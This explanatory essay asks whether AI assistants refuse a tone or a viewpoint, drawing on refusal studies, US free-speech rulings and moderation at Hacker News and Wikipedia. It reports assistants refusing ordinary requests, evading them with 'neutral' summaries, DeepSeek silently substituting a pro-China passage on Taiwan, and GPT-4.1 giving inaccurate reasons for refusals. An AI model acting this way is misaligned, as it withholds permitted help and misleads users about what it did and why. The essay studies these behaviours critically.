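# Do AI assistants refuse a tone or a viewpoint?

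## What is the difference between refusing a tone and refusing a viewpoint?

Companies restrict what their AI assistants, such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek, can write. An assistant may decline to explain how to build a bomb, draft a threat, or write an abusive post about a neighbour. The reason for refusing a political request is harder to identify. If an assistant will not write a post attacking landlords, it may be refusing an abusive tone or the viewpoint itself, and a user who sees one refusal usually cannot tell which.

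Viewpoint is the position someone takes on a question, such as for or against rent control (legal limits on what landlords may charge). Tone is how they express it, from courteous to contemptuous. Topic is the subject itself, regardless of anyone's position on it. An AI assistant can refuse a request because of any of these.

The rules of discussion sites show the difference. Hacker News, a forum for programmers run by the start-up investor Y Combinator, treats most political stories as off-topic. This is a topic rule, because it applies equally to a story praising a tax cut and a story condemning it. The site also has a tone rule against name-calling, under which "That is idiotic; 1 + 1 is 2, not 3" should be shortened to "1 + 1 is 2, not 3". Altman (2015), in *New Hacker News Guideline*, announced another tone rule when he ran Y Combinator, saying that important criticism was fine as long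 as the writer put it respectfully. A viewpoint rule would forbid even polite comments in favour of the tax cut.

Assistants can refuse topics too. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) asked models to repeat Wikipedia articles, because encyclopedic prose gives a model no stylistic reason to object. The version of DeepSeek's chat model available in summer 2025 refused about 31 percent of the articles on subjects that are sensitive in China, while OpenAI's GPT-5 refused 0.4 percent. Tone cannot explain that gap. The natural explanation is topic, though a censor might well regard even a neutral article on the persecution of the Uyghurs as taking a side.

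### Four posts about rent control

Suppose a user asks an assistant for four short posts. The insult is the same on both sides, so neither is ruder.

| | For rent control | Against rent control |
|---|---|---|
| Civil | "Rent control keeps tenants in their homes. The city should adopt it." | "Rent control discourages building. The city should reject it." |
| With an insult | "Rent control keeps tenants in their homes. Only an idiot would oppose it." | "Rent control discourages building. Only an idiot would support it." |

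Different rules would produce different patterns of refusal across the four requests:

| Rule | Civil, for | Civil, against | Insulting, for | Insulting, against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tone rule | writes | writes | refuses | refuses |
| Viewpoint rule against opponents of rent control | writes | refuses | writes | refuses |
| Tone rule enforced on one side only | writes | writes | writes | refuses |
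| Topic rule | refuses | refuses | refuses | refuses |

Testing only insulting posts cannot distinguish a viewpoint rule from a tone rule enforced on one side, because both rules produce the same results for those posts. Civil posts show the difference, but testing only civil posts would make the one-sided tone rule look unbiased. A screenshot of one refused request covers only one of the four combinations of viewpoint and tone, so it reveals little about which rule the assistant follows.

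An assistant can also apply a tone rule and a viewpoint rule together. It would be doing so if it wrote only the civil post for rent control and refused the other three.

A model can answer a request on one try and refuse it on the next. When Dai and colleagues submitted the Wikipedia page on anti-abortion movements to GPT-4.1 a hundred times, the model refused 75 times. Each cell in the table therefore holds a refusal rate, and a bias may show up as a difference between two rates, even without an outright ban.

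### Snark, flamebait and incitement

Name-calling is the simplest case of a hostile tone, because an editor can usually cut the name and leave the rest. Snark is harder to remove. Merriam-Webster's *Word of the Day* (2025) defines it as "an attitude or expression of mocking irreverence and sarcasm". "Rent control, because that went so well last time" contains no rude word to delete, so an editor has to replace the sarcasm with the claim it implies, that an earlier attempt at rent control failed.

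Flamebait is a remark likely to start a hostile exchange, such as "People who want rent control just want someone else to pay their rent." Some definitions require that the writer meant to provoke, but the broader definition, which leaves out intention, fits moderators' experience better. The programmer Simon Willison has quoted Hacker News's moderator, who posts as "dang", as saying that bad actors were a smaller problem for the site than mean or poor comments by otherwise good users who did not realise what they were doing. An assistant can't judge a user's intentions any better than a moderator can. But defining flamebait by its likely effect makes it depend on the audience as well as the words, so a sentence that goes unnoticed among landlords may start a fight among tenants.

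Incitement is speech that urges others to violence or lawless action. Its tone hardly matters, because the objection is to the act it urges. "Tenants should set fire to the letting agent's office on Friday" is still a call to arson with "please" and "with the greatest respect" added.

So a rule against incitement restricts substance, but it need not restrict views on rent control. An opponent of rent control could also urge a crowd to burn the office of the tenants' union. An even-handed assistant would refuse such calls from supporters and opponents alike, but would argue for or against the policy as forcefully as the user liked. Incitement would be a third row in the grid, with the same test for bias as the row of insults.

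### Incivility and intolerance

Researchers who study online comments call the two sides of this boundary incivility and intolerance. Incivility is a rude, disrespectful or dismissive tone. Coe, Kenski and Rains, in a 2014 study of comments on newspaper websites, defined it as "an unnecessary disrespectful tone" towards a forum, its participants or its topics. Intolerance is content that attacks the rights or standing of a group or of political opponents, however polite the wording. In *Beyond Incivility*, Rossini (2022) argued that scholars worried about democracy should focus more on intolerance and less on tone.

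Rossini considers a comment uncivil but not intolerant if cutting the vulgar word or the name-calling would make it civil without changing its substance. "The mayor's rent plan is bloody stupid" is one such comment. Her example of intolerance without incivility is the proposal that people on welfare should not be allowed to vote. It has no offending word, and no cut would make it tolerant without changing its substance.

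How often an objectionable tone and an objectionable viewpoint occur separately depends heavily on the material. Rossini had coders label 12,330 comments on political stories that Brazil's largest news portal shared in 2015. The comments came from Facebook and the news sites. In *Beyond Hate*, Herrmann, Eder and colleagues (2026) labelled 2,030 memes from a collection that other researchers had built to test hate-speech detectors. The shares for the comments are calculated from percentages that Rossini reports.

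| | Rossini: comments | Herrmann and colleagues: memes |
|---|---|---|
| Civil and tolerant | 58% | 50% |
| Uncivil but tolerant | 34% | 13% |
| Civil but intolerant | 4% | 6% |
| Uncivil and intolerant | 4% | 31% |

A filter that deleted every rude comment in the Brazilian set would have missed almost half of the intolerant ones, and about nine in ten of the comments it deleted would have been rude but not intolerant. The same filter would have caught most of the intolerant memes. The comments are the better guide to ordinary political argument, because the meme set's makers deliberately included hateful examples. But the comments are an imperfect guide, because the news sites moderated them and had probably already removed some of the worst.

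People can learn to tell incivility from intolerance, but it takes practice. The two experts who labelled the memes agreed on 88 percent of the incivility labels and 90 percent of the intolerance labels. A trained non-expert agreed with them only about 70 percent of the time on either type of label.

The distinction is also hard to apply to "aspersions", which Herrmann and colleagues count as incivility, meaning attacks that aim to undermine the credibility of a group or institution. A post alleging that the city's housing office takes bribes would seem to qualify. But the allegation is the whole point of the post, and cutting it would change the substance, so by Rossini's test it is more than tone. A moderator who removed the post under a tone rule against aspersions would be suppressing a claim, true or false, about a public body.

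If an assistant has a rule against incivility, a user whose post is merely uncivil can rephrase it and get help. Under a rule against intolerance, rephrasing won't help a user who proposes taking the vote from people on welfare, because the proposal is a position on who should vote. A company may have good reasons to refuse it, but it is then refusing a viewpoint. Rossini recommends that platforms shift their attention from tone to substance, which is a reasonable way to protect vulnerable groups but a poor way to stay neutral between positions.

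### What counts as a refusal

A refusal is any reply that does not do what the user asked, whether or not it says so. An open refusal is easy to recognise because it begins with "I'm sorry, but" or the user gets only an error message.

Evasion looks like help when a user asks for a post against rent control and receives a balanced overview of both sides. In Dai and colleagues' repetition test, assistants sometimes gave a "neutral" summary instead of the article, sometimes proposed to leave passages out, and sometimes began to repeat the text and stopped partway. When asked to repeat a passage about Taiwan, DeepSeek produced different text, which described the island as an "inalienable part of China". The reply replaced one viewpoint with another without an apology or error code, so a user who didn't have the original to hand might never notice.

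Refusing a viewpoint is hardest to spot when the assistant gives one side a weaker answer. It might write both civil posts about rent control, but make one a confident paragraph and the other three cautious sentences followed by a list of objections. The cautious post looks prudent on its own, so a reader would notice the difference only by comparing the two.

A count of open refusals therefore understates how often an assistant fails to do as asked. Dai and colleagues left evasions out of their headline refusal rates, which were 3.9 percent for GPT-4.1 and 1.2 percent for GPT-5. GPT-5 also leaned more towards summaries and partial answers, so some of the apparent drop in refusals may be a change in the form they take.

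Users also can't rely on the reason an assistant gives for refusing. GPT-4.1 attributed about 70 percent of its refusals to the length of the text. One of these was its refusal to repeat the long article on the persecution of the Uyghurs, but it had repeated longer articles in more than 380 other cases. If an assistant says it declined a post because of its tone, a user can check by asking for a post that argues the opposite view in the same tone.

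### Whose tone is at issue

Complaints about refusals often run together three situations in which hostile language plays different parts.

An assistant refuses a tone when it declines to write hostile text, such as a post that mocks landlords. The assistant would be the author of that mockery, and it can still write a civil version of the same argument.

A user may also be hostile to the assistant. "You useless machine, give me the best case for rent control" is a rude request for a civil piece of writing. An assistant that withheld the argument until the user apologised would be enforcing a rule about tone, and the user would go without help arguing for a view that nobody had expressed offensively in public.

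The assistant may also judge what other people have written. Herrmann and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that it was a content moderation assistant and should label each meme as civil or uncivil, and as tolerant or intolerant. If a platform acts on these labels, it may remove posts by people who never spoke to the assistant. The grid of four posts works here too, with "flags" in place of "refuses", but an assistant that passes the test as a writer may still fail it as a judge.

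### Where refusals come from

Much of a model's tendency to refuse comes from training. People, or other models, rate alternative answers to the same request, and the developer adjusts the model towards the answers that score well. Raters who mark down abusive posts teach the model to avoid abuse. If they also mark down posts they disagree with, they teach it to avoid those views too, perhaps without meaning to. Developers write rules to guide this process. A business that builds a product on the model can add a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message.

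Separate filters can also block text before it reaches the user, and ChatGPT appears to use them. According to Dai and colleagues, OpenAI's moderation system checks both the request and the answer. When they ran their Wikipedia articles through that system, violence accounted for 81.5 percent of what it flagged. One flagged passage described the car crash that killed Joe Biden's first wife and daughter. A user whose question about Biden triggered that filter might reasonably suspect a political motive, because they couldn't see that the blocked passage described a crash.

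## Can a rule about tone be neutral between viewpoints?

Most political claims can be made without an insult. If the writer of "Rent control discourages building. Only an idiot would support it" cuts the second sentence, the post still opposes rent control. The same is true of an insulting post that supports it. Most of the rude comments in Rossini's Brazilian sample could have been edited this way. If every view can be expressed civilly, a rule against insults doesn't exclude any view.

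Critics of tone rules reply that contempt, anger and ridicule can be part of what someone means. A resident who calls the mayor's housing plan a joke is claiming that it doesn't deserve serious discussion. Rewriting the remark as a polite list of objections contradicts that claim, because the list discusses the plan seriously.

American judges have argued over this problem for decades, because the First Amendment bars the government from restricting speech for the views it expresses. The amendment doesn't bind companies, so a user can't invoke it against the maker of an AI assistant. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, point out that it protects companies' decisions about what to moderate. But a company that wants a neutral tone rule has to define one, as a legislature would, and judges have tested several definitions in real cases.

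### Cohen's jacket

Paul Robert Cohen wore a jacket that read "Fuck the Draft" to the Los Angeles courthouse. A California court sentenced him to 30 days in jail for disturbing the peace by "offensive conduct". In *Cohen v. California* (1971), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction 5–4.

Justice John Marshall Harlan, writing for the majority, saw no principled way for officials to decide which words are too offensive, since "one man's vulgarity is another's lyric". He added that people choose words "as much for their emotive as their cognitive force", and that the emotion may be the more important part of the message. Had Cohen written "I oppose conscription", he would have stated the same position but lost most of his message. Harlan also feared that governments would ban words as a pretext for banning unpopular views.

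Harlan's point about emotion shows that a tone rule can weaken a speaker's message, but not that it weakens only one side's. Justice Sonia Sotomayor drew this distinction in *Iancu v. Brunetti* (2019), a later Supreme Court trademark case. As she read *Cohen*, nothing suggested that California would have accepted an equally profane jacket praising the draft. She granted that "without the profanity, the message is not quite the same", but a ban on all profanity would still treat supporters and opponents of the draft alike.

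People who ask whether tone and viewpoint are separable may be asking whether a civil version says everything the rude version said, and often it doesn't. They may instead be asking whether each side can still state its position and gives up the same means of expression. Neutrality depends on this second standard, and a tone rule can meet it.

### Anger and tone policing

Equal treatment may still be unfair if one side has more to be angry about. *The Aptness of Anger* (Srinivasan, 2018) starts with a 1965 debate at the Cambridge Union, where the novelist James Baldwin described what America had done to its Black citizens. His opponent, the conservative editor William F. Buckley, largely granted the injustice but warned that anger would make things worse.

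Srinivasan replies that anger can be apt even when it does no good. On her account, a person's anger is apt if they are angry because of a real moral violation that they know about, and if their anger is in proportion to it. By getting angry in this way, people register an injustice and call on others to recognise it. People who have to choose between apt anger and improving their situation suffer a further wrong, which she calls affective injustice.

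Srinivasan argues that keeping anger out of politics protects the status quo, because oppressed people have the most reason to be angry. Her argument supports the complaint of "tone policing", which people make when someone criticises how they express a grievance instead of answering it. For example, calling a woman "shrill" attributes her anger to her character, so nobody has to ask whether she has a reason for it.

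Srinivasan thinks the obvious reply, that people may feel as angry as they like provided they speak calmly, misunderstands anger. For many people a raised voice is part of being angry, so permission to feel anger without showing it is worth little. She extends the point to political rhetoric, since for speakers like Baldwin and Malcolm X, getting angry seems to have involved finding words for their anger.

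Srinivasan's answer has less force against an AI assistant. A tenant who asks for a draft has already let the assistant choose the wording, and can add an insult before posting it. The tenant can also express anger without insults, as in "My landlord left my children without heating for six weeks, and I am furious." A rule against name-calling would allow that sentence, but a rule requiring calm would not. Srinivasan's argument is therefore a strong objection to requiring calm but a weak one to banning name-calling.

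If a company excused insults that express justified anger, its tone rule would become a viewpoint rule. Bertram (2019), in *Haters gonna hate*, observes that anyone who judges whether anger is apt needs an independent theory of morality. To excuse a tenant's insults, for example, an assistant would first have to decide that the landlord had done wrong, which may be what the two sides dispute.

In *Mere Civility* (2017), the political theorist Teresa Bejan draws on seventeenth-century arguments about religious toleration to defend a less demanding kind of civility. Maryland's Toleration Act of 1649 banned seventeen offensive names, including "Puritan" and "popish priest", as well as any other reproachful term about religion. The list protected both Protestants and Catholics. But Bejan writes that, in practice, punishing incivility was hard to distinguish from persecuting groups with a reputation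 for it, such as Catholics and the early Quakers.

Bejan compares three thinkers of the period. Thomas Hobbes wanted the sovereign to regulate speech to keep disagreements quiet. John Locke wanted people to disagree respectfully and reasonably, and he did not extend toleration to Catholics, atheists or the intolerant. Roger Williams, the founder of Rhode Island, expected people to despise each other's beliefs and tolerated all the groups Locke excluded. He asked only for what Bejan calls "a minimal, occasionally contemptuous adherence" to local rules of respectful behaviour.

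Bejan prefers Williams's model. Altman's requirement that criticism be respectful is closer to Locke's, and it makes it easier for a moderator to judge a hostile opinion disrespectful in itself. An assistant that followed Williams's model would refuse a short list of abuses but would still write, with open scorn, that landlords live off other people's work.

### When a tone rule contains a viewpoint

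Some rules about tone look neutral between viewpoints until someone applies them to both sides of an argument. In 1990 several teenagers burned a cross in the fenced yard of a Black family in St Paul, Minnesota. The city charged one of them under an ordinance against symbols that arouse "anger, alarm, or resentment" on the basis of race, colour, creed, religion or gender. Minnesota's highest court held that the ordinance covered only "fighting words" (personal abuse likely to provoke a violent reaction), which governments may ban.

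The Supreme Court still struck the ordinance down, in *R.A.V. v. City of St. Paul* (1992). In the opinion, extracted by Oxford University Press, Justice Antonin Scalia compared fighting words to a noisy sound truck. A government may restrict the noise, but not out of hostility to the message. St Paul had restricted only some fighting words. Under its ordinance, a placard could call all "anti-Catholic bigots" misbegotten, but an opponent's placard could not say the same of all "papists". Scalia wrote that the city had no authority to let one side "fight freestyle" while holding the other to boxing rules.

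Justice Byron White, with three colleagues, agreed that the ordinance was invalid but rejected this reasoning. He wrote that people use fighting words to provoke or injure, not to exchange views, so banning some of them does not remove any view from debate. His argument is persuasive for a cross burning outside a family's home but less so for assistants, because users often want insults as part of an argument about policy. Instructing an assistant not to insult tenants, without a matching instruction about landlords, would favour the tenants' side.

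The federal law in *Matal v. Tam* (2017) barred the registration of trademarks that "disparage" any person, living or dead. All eight justices who took part found that it discriminated by viewpoint, although they split evenly over the reasoning. Justice Anthony Kennedy objected that an owner could register a positive mark about someone but not a derogatory one. The law discriminated by viewpoint even though it protected everyone, because praise and blame are opposing views.

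A rule against disparaging either landlords or tenants would have the same problem. It treats the two sides of the rent control debate alike, but it isn't neutral on whether landlords are greedy. A user could get a post saying they are generous but not one saying they are greedy. So a rule can be neutral on one question and partisan on another. To avoid this, a tone rule has to be about wording, so that it allows "landlords are greedy" even if it bars "landlords are greedy pigs".

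Two years after *Tam*, the justices argued over whether a ban could cover only the way a message is expressed. Erik Brunetti had tried to register FUCT as the name of a clothing line, and the trademark office refused because the law barred "immoral" or "scandalous" marks. The office had also rejected MARIJUANA COLA while registering SAY NO TO DRUGS as part of a longer slogan. The government asked the Court to uphold the law but apply it only to marks that offend by their "mode of expression", whatever their message.

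All nine justices agreed that the statute's "immoral" standard was unconstitutional because it favours conventional moral views, but they disagreed about "scandalous". Sotomayor, Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Stephen Breyer would have limited the word to obscenity, vulgarity and profanity. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the six-justice majority, replied that it covers offensive ideas as well as offensive ways of expressing them, and that judges may not rewrite a statute to narrow it. A company that tells its assistant to avoid "offensive" content risks the same confusion between ideas and the way they are expressed.

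Kagan left open whether Congress could ban vulgar wording alone. Justice Samuel Alito, who joined her opinion, thought it could, because the word that Brunetti's mark suggests "is not needed to express any idea". Four of the nine justices, including Alito, accepted that a rule about manner alone was possible, and none ruled it out.

Rebecca Tushnet (2019), in the blog post *Iancu v. Brunetti, No. 18–302*, disputes Alito's claim that inoffensive words would convey the same meaning. She notes that none of the justices would use the swear word itself, which suggests that it has a power its substitutes lack. Breyer defended a profanity rule better than Alito did, by arguing that such words, standing alone, don't typically express a viewpoint. For example, a swear word can intensify an attack on the draft or a defence of it.

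### Incitement

Incitement needs a separate rule. The American test comes from *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), which Breyer quoted in *Brunetti*. It lets a government punish a call to break the law only if the words are both "directed to inciting or producing imminent lawless action" and likely to produce it.

| Part of the test | Speech that meets it | Speech that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Directed to producing action | A speaker urges a crowd to burn the letting agent's office | A reporter quotes the speaker |
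| Imminent | "Burn it now" | "One day tenants will have to rise up" |
| Lawless action | Arson | A lawful march |
| Likely | An angry crowd is outside with petrol | The speaker is alone in the street |

The test doesn't refer to the speaker's cause or manners, so it applies equally to a tenant and a landlord. An assistant can't apply it fully, because it usually doesn't know when the user will publish a post or who will read it, and so can't judge whether violence is imminent or likely. For that reason, a company will probably want a broader rule. But if the company drops the imminence requirement, its assistant may also refuse to argue that tenants will one day have to rise up. That claim is a political position, so the assistant would be refusing a viewpoint.

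### How neutral can an assistant be?

Fisher and colleagues define political neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others, and argue that no assistant can fully achieve it. A moderate position is still a position, and declining to take one favours whichever side is already stronger. The ideal itself rests on values such as tolerance and civility, which not everyone shares. Neutrality is also technically difficult because models learn from biased human material and their answers vary, so a model that is neutral on average can still give a biased answer.

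The argument about civility applies directly to tone rules, but only in a narrow range of cases. Some early Quakers were uncivil as a matter of conscience, so a rule against incivility could not be neutral towards them, but that doesn't make the rule biased about rent control. The argument that inaction helps the stronger side is more troubling for an assistant that refuses a whole topic. A landlords' association that can pay writers would lose less from the refusal than a tenant who can't.

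Fisher and colleagues follow the philosopher Joseph Raz in treating neutrality as a matter of degree. They propose eight ways to approximate it, at three levels, and each way has drawbacks.

| Level | Techniques | Some drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| A single output | Refuse; give related information without answering; present all reasonable views; answer and label the bias | Refusal withholds help; presenting many views can overload users or lend weak views credibility |
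| A whole system | Respond consistently across users and topics; mirror each user's views; disclose the system's biases | Consistency limits personalisation; mirroring can reinforce prejudice; disclosure doesn't remove a bias |
| All systems in use | Offer assistants with a variety of biases | Users may get contradictory answers and need to know each assistant's bias |

Whether an assistant should present several views depends on the request. Doing so is a sensible way to answer "Is rent control a good idea?" but evades a request for a post against rent control. Fisher and colleagues put political opinion questions to several models and found that GPT-4o presented multiple views in 99.3 percent of its answers, while DeepSeek's R1 took a side in about 21 percent. GPT-4o also labelled the answers, and human checkers agreed with a sample of its labels only 75 percent of the time.

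A tone rule has to be neutral across the whole system. An assistant can refuse to insult landlords and still be neutral if it also refuses to insult tenants. Fisher and colleagues warn that refusing only one side can bias the system even if each refusal looks cautious. A user who is refused a scornful post could go to another assistant, which would soften the effect of a strict rule, but only if other companies had chosen different rules.

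### What a neutral tone rule would have to satisfy

Full neutrality may be out of reach, but a company could still write a rule that doesn't favour either side of an ordinary policy dispute. The rule would have to meet these conditions:

- It describes forms of wording, such as slurs and name-calling, and applies whatever the speaker's position and whoever the target is. "Offensive" and "disparaging" are too broad because they also cover ideas.
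- The assistant will write a civil version of any position that it refuses to put rudely, including a harsh accusation. If the company won't allow any version, it is refusing the view and should say so.
- The rule leaves room for anger and scorn that don't use the forbidden wording.
- It makes no exception for insults that the company thinks the target deserves.
- The assistant applies the same threshold to both sides, so that reversing the viewpoint while keeping the tone fixed doesn't change how often it refuses.

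Anyone can check most of these conditions by reading the rule, but only tests of the assistant can show whether it applies the same threshold to both sides. Sotomayor thought even a neutrally worded ban on vulgar trademarks would need to be checked in practice, and she expected courts to hear complaints that officials had used it against particular views. She did not think a rule became viewpoint discrimination merely because it affected one side more. A rule against insults, for example, would affect one side more if that side used more insults.

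## How do Hacker News and Wikipedia enforce rules about tone?

Someone has to apply even a well-worded tone rule to real arguments, and moderators and volunteers at Hacker News and Wikipedia have done this since the 2000s. Both sites try to police behaviour rather than opinions, but their rules cover more than tone. Hacker News limits which topics people may raise, and Wikipedia limits how one-sided an article may be.

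### Comments on Hacker News

Hacker News's guidelines define the site's subject as "anything that gratifies one's intellectual curiosity". Commenters should be kind, "edit out swipes", and avoid flamebait, sneering and angry rants. One rule cuts "That is idiotic" from a correction about 1 + 1, and another shortens "Did you even read the article? It mentions that" to "The article mentions that". Both edits remove a jab at the other person and keep the correction.

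Hacker News moderators sometimes enforce these rules by replying in the thread. In one 2026 reply, the moderator dang quoted the rules on sneering and name-calling, and added that sneering is "reliably a marker of bad comments and worse threads".

Under the Hacker News guidelines, users should also avoid "shallow dismissals" and answer the strongest plausible version of what someone said. A moderator might call "Rent control has never worked anywhere" a shallow dismissal even though it contains no insult. Cutting words wouldn't fix the comment; its writer would have to add a reason or an example. Supporters of rent control can meet that standard as easily as opponents.

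The ban on "political or ideological battle" is harder to classify. In 2021 dang explained that people in battle mode use "hardened pre-existing points to bash each other's positions" instead of responding to what interests them. Moderators start banning accounts that are used primarily for such battles, so they have to look at an account's history as well as its wording. A tenants' organiser or a landlords' lobbyist who posted only about rent control might be at risk even if most of their comments were polite. The rule favours neither of them, but it is harder on people with a cause than on people with a passing interest.

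### Political stories on Hacker News

Most political stories are off-topic on Hacker News, even when they are written politely. In 2019 the moderator dang argued that banning every topic that provokes somebody would eventually exclude almost everything, including history and city planning, while allowing every political fight would ruin the site for curious readers. The moderators therefore exclude topics that are purely political or purely sensational, or that have usually led to flamewars (long hostile exchanges). He admitted that this line is fuzzy and that other moderators might draw it elsewhere.

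In late 2016, the moderators tried a stricter rule, declaring all political stories off-topic for a week and promising to remove any they saw. The Nexus' *Learning from Hacker News' "Detox" Experiment* reproduces the announcement. When they ended the experiment, the moderators said they had learned that people could not agree on what counted as politics. A company that told its assistant to avoid politics would run into the same problem.

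In late 2025 dang wrote that the moderators want users to flag most political stories, because Hacker News would otherwise become a current-affairs site. He compared the site to a toy shop, which doesn't suppress food by not selling it. Moderators override the flags when a story contains significant new information, appeals to curiosity and could lead to a substantive discussion, provided there haven't been too many political stories lately.

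Some users want the site to restrict viewpoints instead. In a 2019 exchange, dang agreed with one of them that complete neutrality was impossible, but said that picking a side and banning the other would destroy the community. The user doubted this, complained of "moderation that cares more about tone than content", and asked him to ban fascists so that people who felt unsafe would join. The user's complaint is similar to Rossini's worry about civil but intolerant comments.

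### Flags, penalties and overheated threads

According to its FAQ, Hacker News ranks stories by dividing their points by a power of their age, then adjusts the result. Users and moderators have several ways to make a post less visible or bring it back. Some of these depend on a user's karma, roughly the upvotes they have received minus the downvotes.

| Tool | Who uses it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
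| Downvote | Users with enough karma | A comment fades; stories can't receive downvotes |
| Flag | Users with a little karma | A post loses rank, and enough flags kill it |
| Downweight | Moderators and software | A story moves down the page |
| Bury | Moderators | A story falls much further, usually because it is a duplicate |
| Kill | Moderators, software or user flags | Readers see the post only if they turn on "showdead" |
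| Vouch | Users with a little karma | Enough vouches restore a killed post |

The programmer Drew DeVault recorded the front page every five minutes for several months to see how moderators used these tools. In *Analyzing HN moderation & censorship* (DeVault, 2017), he found that stories often dropped in rank when someone changed their titles. The moderators told him that downweighting was the only moderator penalty they used often, typically on stories that were "unsubstantive, baity or sensational". Moderators usually warn established users before banning them.

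DeVault thought most moderator decisions were reasonable but was more critical of users' flags. His examples of questionable flagging included a story linking Hurricane Harvey to human activity, one about people shaming white-owned restaurants for serving ethnic food, and one about JavaScript syntax. He picked these by hand, so they don't show how common the problem is. He suspected people flag stories they merely dislike because they can't downvote stories.

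*An Update on Hacker News* (Altman, 2014) describes a brief experiment in which software killed comments that had received enough downvotes. Hacker News reversed the change after users objected that this was too harsh a punishment for unpopular opinions. Flags can still kill a comment, but moderators can restore it if they think the flags were unfair.

Hacker News moderator dang believes that some users flag political stories because they want less politics on the site, while others dislike a particular story's politics. Moderators usually take flagging rights away from accounts that flag only political stories and always from the same side. In January 2026 dang checked every account that had flagged one disputed story and found about half a dozen that seemed to flag for exclusively political reasons, which he called a small fraction of the total. He also listed other stories that the remaining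 accounts had flagged, on subjects from databases to cats.

That is evidence against an organised campaign, but it doesn't rule out bias in the flags on the disputed story. Someone who regularly flags dull programming posts may still flag a political story because they disagree with it. In 2026 dang said the site would probably start asking users why they flagged a post, with "spam", "offtopic" and "mean" among the choices. The answers would help moderators separate complaints about tone from complaints about topic, although a user who disliked a view could still choose "mean".

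Software also demotes stories whose discussions look overheated. The site's published code multiplied a story's score by (votes ÷ comments)² if it had more than 20 comments and more comments than votes. The blog post *How ranking works* (2013) reported that the live site seemed to apply the penalty only after 40 comments and to cube the ratio instead of squaring it. The formula treats a high ratio of comments to votes as a sign of a quarrel without examining what the comments say, so it can also penalize friendly threads. In 2020, dang wrote that moderators review the stories it catches and lift the penalty from threads that aren't flamewars.

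*How Hacker News stays interesting* (Fisher, 2019) describes how a post by the programmer Jim Fisher lost its place at the top of the front page, partly because of this software. The post was about his parents' belief that the Earth is flat, and he had tried to describe them respectfully. It had 211 comments and 173 points when he checked. Under the 2013 formula, the penalty would have multiplied its score by about 0.67 with the square, or 0.55 with the cube. A moderator had also penalised the post, and users had flagged it.

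The moderators told Fisher that the penalties were primarily about the discussion such articles produce, "not about the article itself". Several commenters had attacked him for writing about his parents. He accepted the decision, but he was penalized for other people's tone. An assistant would do something similar if it refused to write a polite post about rent control because such posts tend to start fights.

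### Wikipedia's rules for editors and articles

Wikipedia has separate rules for how its volunteer editors talk to each other and how they write articles. It forbids personal attacks everywhere on the site, and administrators, who are editors with extra powers, can block offenders. The civility rules are broader. *Wikitruth Through Wikiorder* (Hoffman and Mehra, 2009) quotes a ruling that users should behave "reasonably, calmly, and courteously". Srinivasan's objection to rules that require calm therefore applies to Wikipedia more than it would to a site that banned only insults.

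Wikipedia articles must also have a neutral point of view, which means "representing fairly, and as far as possible without bias, all significant views" published by reliable sources. Editors may hold any opinion on rent control, for example, but they may not use the article to promote that opinion. An editor who courteously rewrote the article as a case against rent control would break this policy, while one who proposed a balanced paragraph but called a colleague an idiot for rejecting it would break only the civility rules.

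When Wikipedia editors disagree, they are supposed to discuss the article on its "talk page" first. They can then ask other editors to comment. If a serious quarrel over behaviour continues, someone can take it to the Arbitration Committee, an elected panel of editors. The committee can reprimand people, bar them from certain articles or subjects, or ban them from the whole site. Under the arbitration policy, it "does not rule on content", though it may suggest how editors could settle a dispute about an article.

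Hoffman and Mehra describe a dispute over whether Charles Darwin's Wikipedia article should mention that he and Abraham Lincoln were born on the same day. The parties submitted more than 30,000 words of evidence. The arbitrators banned two editors for a month because they had failed to cooperate, and barred one of them from editing the articles on either man. They didn't decide whether the birthday belonged in the article, so other editors could continue to debate it.

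### What the arbitrators punish

To see whether such cases were typical, Hoffman and Mehra collected the committee's decisions from January 2005 to September 2007. They and fourteen students coded the misconduct and penalties in 268 of them. Many cases involved more than one kind of misconduct.

| Finding | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Antisocial conduct, such as incivility, harassment or vandalism | 65% |
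| Obstructing consensus, such as repeatedly reversing other people's edits | 47% |
| Breaking editing policies, including neutral point of view | 42% |
| Impersonation, such as using secret second accounts | 28% |
| Defying the committee or evading its decisions | 10% |
| Disorder across a whole article | 7% |

The researchers then used a statistical model to estimate how each kind of misconduct affected the penalty. In a case with average findings, the chance of a caution or probation was 63 percent and the chance of a site-wide ban was 16 percent. Rudeness was a common finding, but the committee was less likely to caution people for it than for bad editing. The estimated chance of a caution was 44 percent for antisocial conduct without bad editing or obstruction, and 56 percent for bad editing alone.

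Hoffman and Mehra conclude that Wikipedia's arbitration system ignores the content of disputes and focuses on conduct. That conclusion seems to need qualifying, because in their own data a finding of bad editing raised the chance of a ban from a whole subject from about 15 to 40 percent, and violations of neutral point of view contributed most to that effect. Arbitrators can hardly decide that an editor has written a biased article without considering its content. The researchers also didn't record which side each editor took, so their data can't show whether arbitrators treated both sides alike.

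A penalty for conduct can also remove most of the people on one side of a dispute. *Canceling Disputes* (Grisel, 2023) mentions a case about the article on the Church of Scientology, after which Wikipedia blocked all edits from the Church's internet addresses. The arbitration committee may have had good reasons, but the block affected people who were likely to share a view of the Church.

Grisel studied cases from 2004 to 2020 and interviewed people involved in them. He argues that well-connected editors can use their networks to escape punishment for breaking the rules. One editor whom the committee had punished told him that it was "easier to restrict one person rather than one hundred". An account from someone who lost a case is weak evidence by itself, but a former arbitrator also said that the committee found it very hard to resist when enough people pushed the other way. If most established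 editors on a subject share a view, this pressure could lead the committee to enforce a conduct rule more strictly against the minority.

A newer study, *Conflict and Control*, examined 1,483 proposed cases from 2004 to 2023. It found that the committee's likelihood of accepting a case was associated with the filing editor's role, experience and number of edits. Experienced editors may prepare better cases, so the association doesn't prove favouritism.

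Others think the committee should pay more attention to content. The committee ruled on a dispute over Holocaust history and barred two editors from the subject. In Chapman University's *Ruling on Wikipedia's Distortion of Holocaust History Lacks Depth*, the historian Shira Klein accused the committee of looking only at conduct, such as uncivil language, and ignoring "egregiously false content" that she and a co-author had reported. Her complaint shows the drawback of leaving opinions alone, since a courteous editor can do more damage to an encyclopedia than a rude one.

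### How often anyone acts on a personal attack

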